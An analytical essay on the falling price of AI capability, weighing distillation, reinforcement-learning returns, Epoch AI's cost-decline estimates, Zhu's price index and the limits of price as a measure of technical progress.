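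Gundlach and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning made models better at mathematics and programming without directly raising inference costs. Toby Ord found that longer answers accounted for most of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain on OTIS Mock AIME. Both can be true, because a model with cheaper tokens can write much longer answers for the same money.

A budget can also be used to compare effort settings of one model, which a training-compute metric can't distinguish because they share the same training run. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured the cost per task of running its Intelligence Index on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family. At maximum effort, the mid-sized Terra cost $0.55 per task and the small Luna $0.21. For every effort setting of Terra, some setting of Luna or the larger Sol either scored higher at no extra cost or matched its score for less.

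### Byrnes's explanation by distillation

Steven Byrnes accepts the 3-fold estimate and, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, proposes that distillation is the main cause. As the largest models improve, so do the small models trained on their outputs, which then pass thresholds that used to require a bigger model.

Some of the price data fit the idea that distillation helped lower prices. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds that the posted prices of existing models fell by only about 7% a year. Most of the improvement for buyers came from new models, priced close to the models they surpassed. If better serving software were the main cause, existing models should also have become much cheaper, unless sellers kept the savings. Gundlach and colleagues also found that prices fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of GPQA scores and only 1.7-fold in the lowest. They mention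 both distillation and mixture-of-experts designs as possible reasons, and a new model can be better value for many reasons besides distillation.

Distillation fits other cases less well. GPT-5.2 reached o4-mini's FrontierMath score more cheaply by using fewer tokens, even though each token cost more. Byrnes could count some of this saving as distillation, because his definition includes training a model to reach the same answers with less thinking. But this is not a case of a small, cheap model catching up with a large one.

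Distillation also can't explain price cuts for a model that is already on sale. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that OpenAI lowered Luna's price three weeks after launch and credited more efficient serving. According to Willison (2026), input tokens now cost $0.20 per million, a fifth of the price of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, which Luna had previously matched. He quotes OpenAI attributing a 20% reduction in serving costs to rewriting the low-level code that runs on the chips. That reduction would justify a 1.25-fold price cut, so the remaining factor of 4 in the fivefold cut must come from further efficiency work, a smaller margin, or both.

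I think distillation could plausibly be the largest single cause, but nobody has measured its share. Measuring it would require knowing which models were distilled from other models, and developers often don't disclose this.

### Ord and Epoch AI on lasting costs

Ord argues that the shift from pre-training to reasoning creates a lasting economic burden, because developers must pay for inference every time someone uses a model. He also thinks that scaling reinforcement learning (RL) gives poor returns. On a chart OpenAI published with o1, 100 times more inference compute raised the score on a mathematics contest from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. The slope for RL is roughly half the slope for inference, so matching the gain from inference would take 100², or 10,000, times more RL compute.

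Epoch AI replies that this figure rests on a few points read from a chart without numbers on its horizontal axis. Better RL algorithms can also change the slope. In one study, at a much smaller scale than o1, an improved method had more than twice the slope of GRPO. If OpenAI doubled its slope, Ord's factor of 10,000 would fall to about 100.

Epoch AI's main objection is that the cost of a given capability falls quickly, by very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. In its example, which uses the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 when AI can first do it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years. At 5-fold a year, reaching $500 would take almost three years. Epoch AI also warns that models below some size may never become capable agents, and that distilled models are more brittle than their benchmark scores suggest.

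A later Epoch AI report, *The Plunging Price of Thought* (2026) by Luke Emberson and David Roodman, estimates that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, they used five benchmarks, counted the tokens each model consumed, and assumed that users always switch to the cheapest model that reaches a given score. On GPQA Diamond, the cost of one level of performance fell from $0.30 per question with o3 to $0.0004 with Luna in less than 18 months. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* similarly claims that Luna matches the leading models of a year earlier at about 6% of the cost per task, but OpenAI is describing its own product.

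The decline is steepest just after a model first reaches a new level, averaging 66% a quarter (about 75-fold a year). Two years later, it averages 32% a quarter (about 5-fold a year). According to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, Emberson and Roodman think the first seller may be able to charge extra until competitors arrive. They didn't test this, but if they are right, part of the early fall is the loss of a temporary markup.

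These figures answer only part of Ord's argument. The cost of last year's abilities falls quickly, but users who always want the newest ones can still pay more each year, as Gundlach and colleagues found. Another reply, from Redwood Research, is that costs have risen because models now complete longer tasks. At the task length where leading models succeed half the time, they cost about 3% as much as human labour, and this share has not increased. If a one-hour job costs $100 in wages and a ten-hour job costs $1,000, the AI's cost rises from $3 to $30, but it remains just as competitive with human labour.

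That is a good reason not to treat every rise in cost per task as a growing burden, but it doesn't explain the 3- to 18-fold rise in Gundlach's data. The benchmark questions there stayed the same, and the extra spending bought a higher score on them.

### Zhu's index and the length of the window

Zhu's price index covers the whole market instead of following the cheapest model at each level. Zhu first estimates each model's capability, θ, from 64 benchmarks and then fits

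ln(price) = α + β·θ + δ_t

where δ_t is the price level in month t for a model of constant capability. Because the premium for capability changes over time, Zhu refits the equation over short overlapping windows and joins the results. The price per token at constant capability fell by 0.51 a year in logarithms, or about 40%, between January 2025 and July 2026. This is far slower than the other estimates, probably because buyers as a group don't get the savings available to someone who always picks the cheapest adequate model.

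The first version of the paper also reported that the price per completed task had stopped falling. Zhu has since withdrawn that result. In the revised version, even the direction of the trend depends on the method.

| Method | Months covered | Yearly change in price per task | 95% interval (in logarithms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One regression for all months | April 2025 to July 2026 | 36% rise | −0.61 to +1.45 |
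| 7-month windows | September 2025 to July 2026 | 120% rise | −0.16 to +1.75 |
| 13-month windows | March to July 2026 | 38% fall | −1.45 to +0.62 |

A longer window needs more months of data before it gives its first result, so the three series cover different periods. All three intervals include zero. The main weakness is the token counts, which Artificial Analysis measured once, in July or August 2026, and which Zhu had to apply to every earlier month. The index therefore neither supports nor contradicts Epoch AI's 13-fold estimate, which also draws largely on models that Zhu's task data don't cover.

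Even the per-token result depends on how one measures quality. Zhu's tests flagged six older benchmarks that may have leaked into training data. With all the benchmarks included, the yearly decline is between 0.51 and 0.89 in log units, depending on how Zhu treats uncertainty in the capability estimates. Dropping the six lowered the decline to between 0.34 and 0.38 but left the ranking of models almost unchanged. Under the treatment that gives 0.51, which Zhu had chosen in advance, the slowdown is small enough to be due to chance. The decline can change even when the ranking barely does, because an index at constant capability depends on the distances between models as well as their order.

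### Prompting at the buyer's price

Counting inference compute can greatly reduce the measured gain from a prompt. On GSM8K, chain-of-thought prompting would let a PaLM model about 23 times smaller match the largest one without it, which would reduce training compute about 23-fold. The smaller model also uses about 23 times less compute per token, but if the chain of thought makes answers ten times as long, compute per answer falls only about 2.3-fold. If it makes them 23 times as long, there would be no reduction per answer.

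The price per task can also reflect gains that training compute doesn't measure. For example, OpenAI's adapter for ARC-AGI-3 raised GPT-6 Astra's score and lowered the cost of the runs without changing the model's weights.

But a price can fall without any change in the computation behind it. If an answer takes 80 cents' worth of computing and the seller cuts its price from $2 to 50 cents, the price falls fourfold with no technical progress, and the seller loses 30 cents on every answer. Tom's Hardware's *AI companies are now racing to the bottom* argues that companies are cutting prices even though AI has not suddenly become cheaper to run, and attributes Anthropic's recent profits to a temporary cut-price deal for computing. OpenAI, by contrast, stresses efficiency when explaining its own price cuts. Outsiders can't tell how much of a price cut comes from efficiency without knowing the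 company's costs, and large customers may pay less than the list price because of private discounts.

Prices also don't show the cost of training, including the cost of training a distilled model's teacher. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training leading models has risen about 3.5-fold a year. This spending affects the price of an answer only if the seller tries to recover it.

Price measures cannot directly value a capability that nobody sold a year earlier. Astra, for example, far outscored earlier models on ARC-AGI-3, so its level of performance had no earlier price from which to calculate a decline. A regression like Zhu's can estimate an earlier price by extrapolating the relationship between capability and price, but nobody could have bought that performance at the estimated price.
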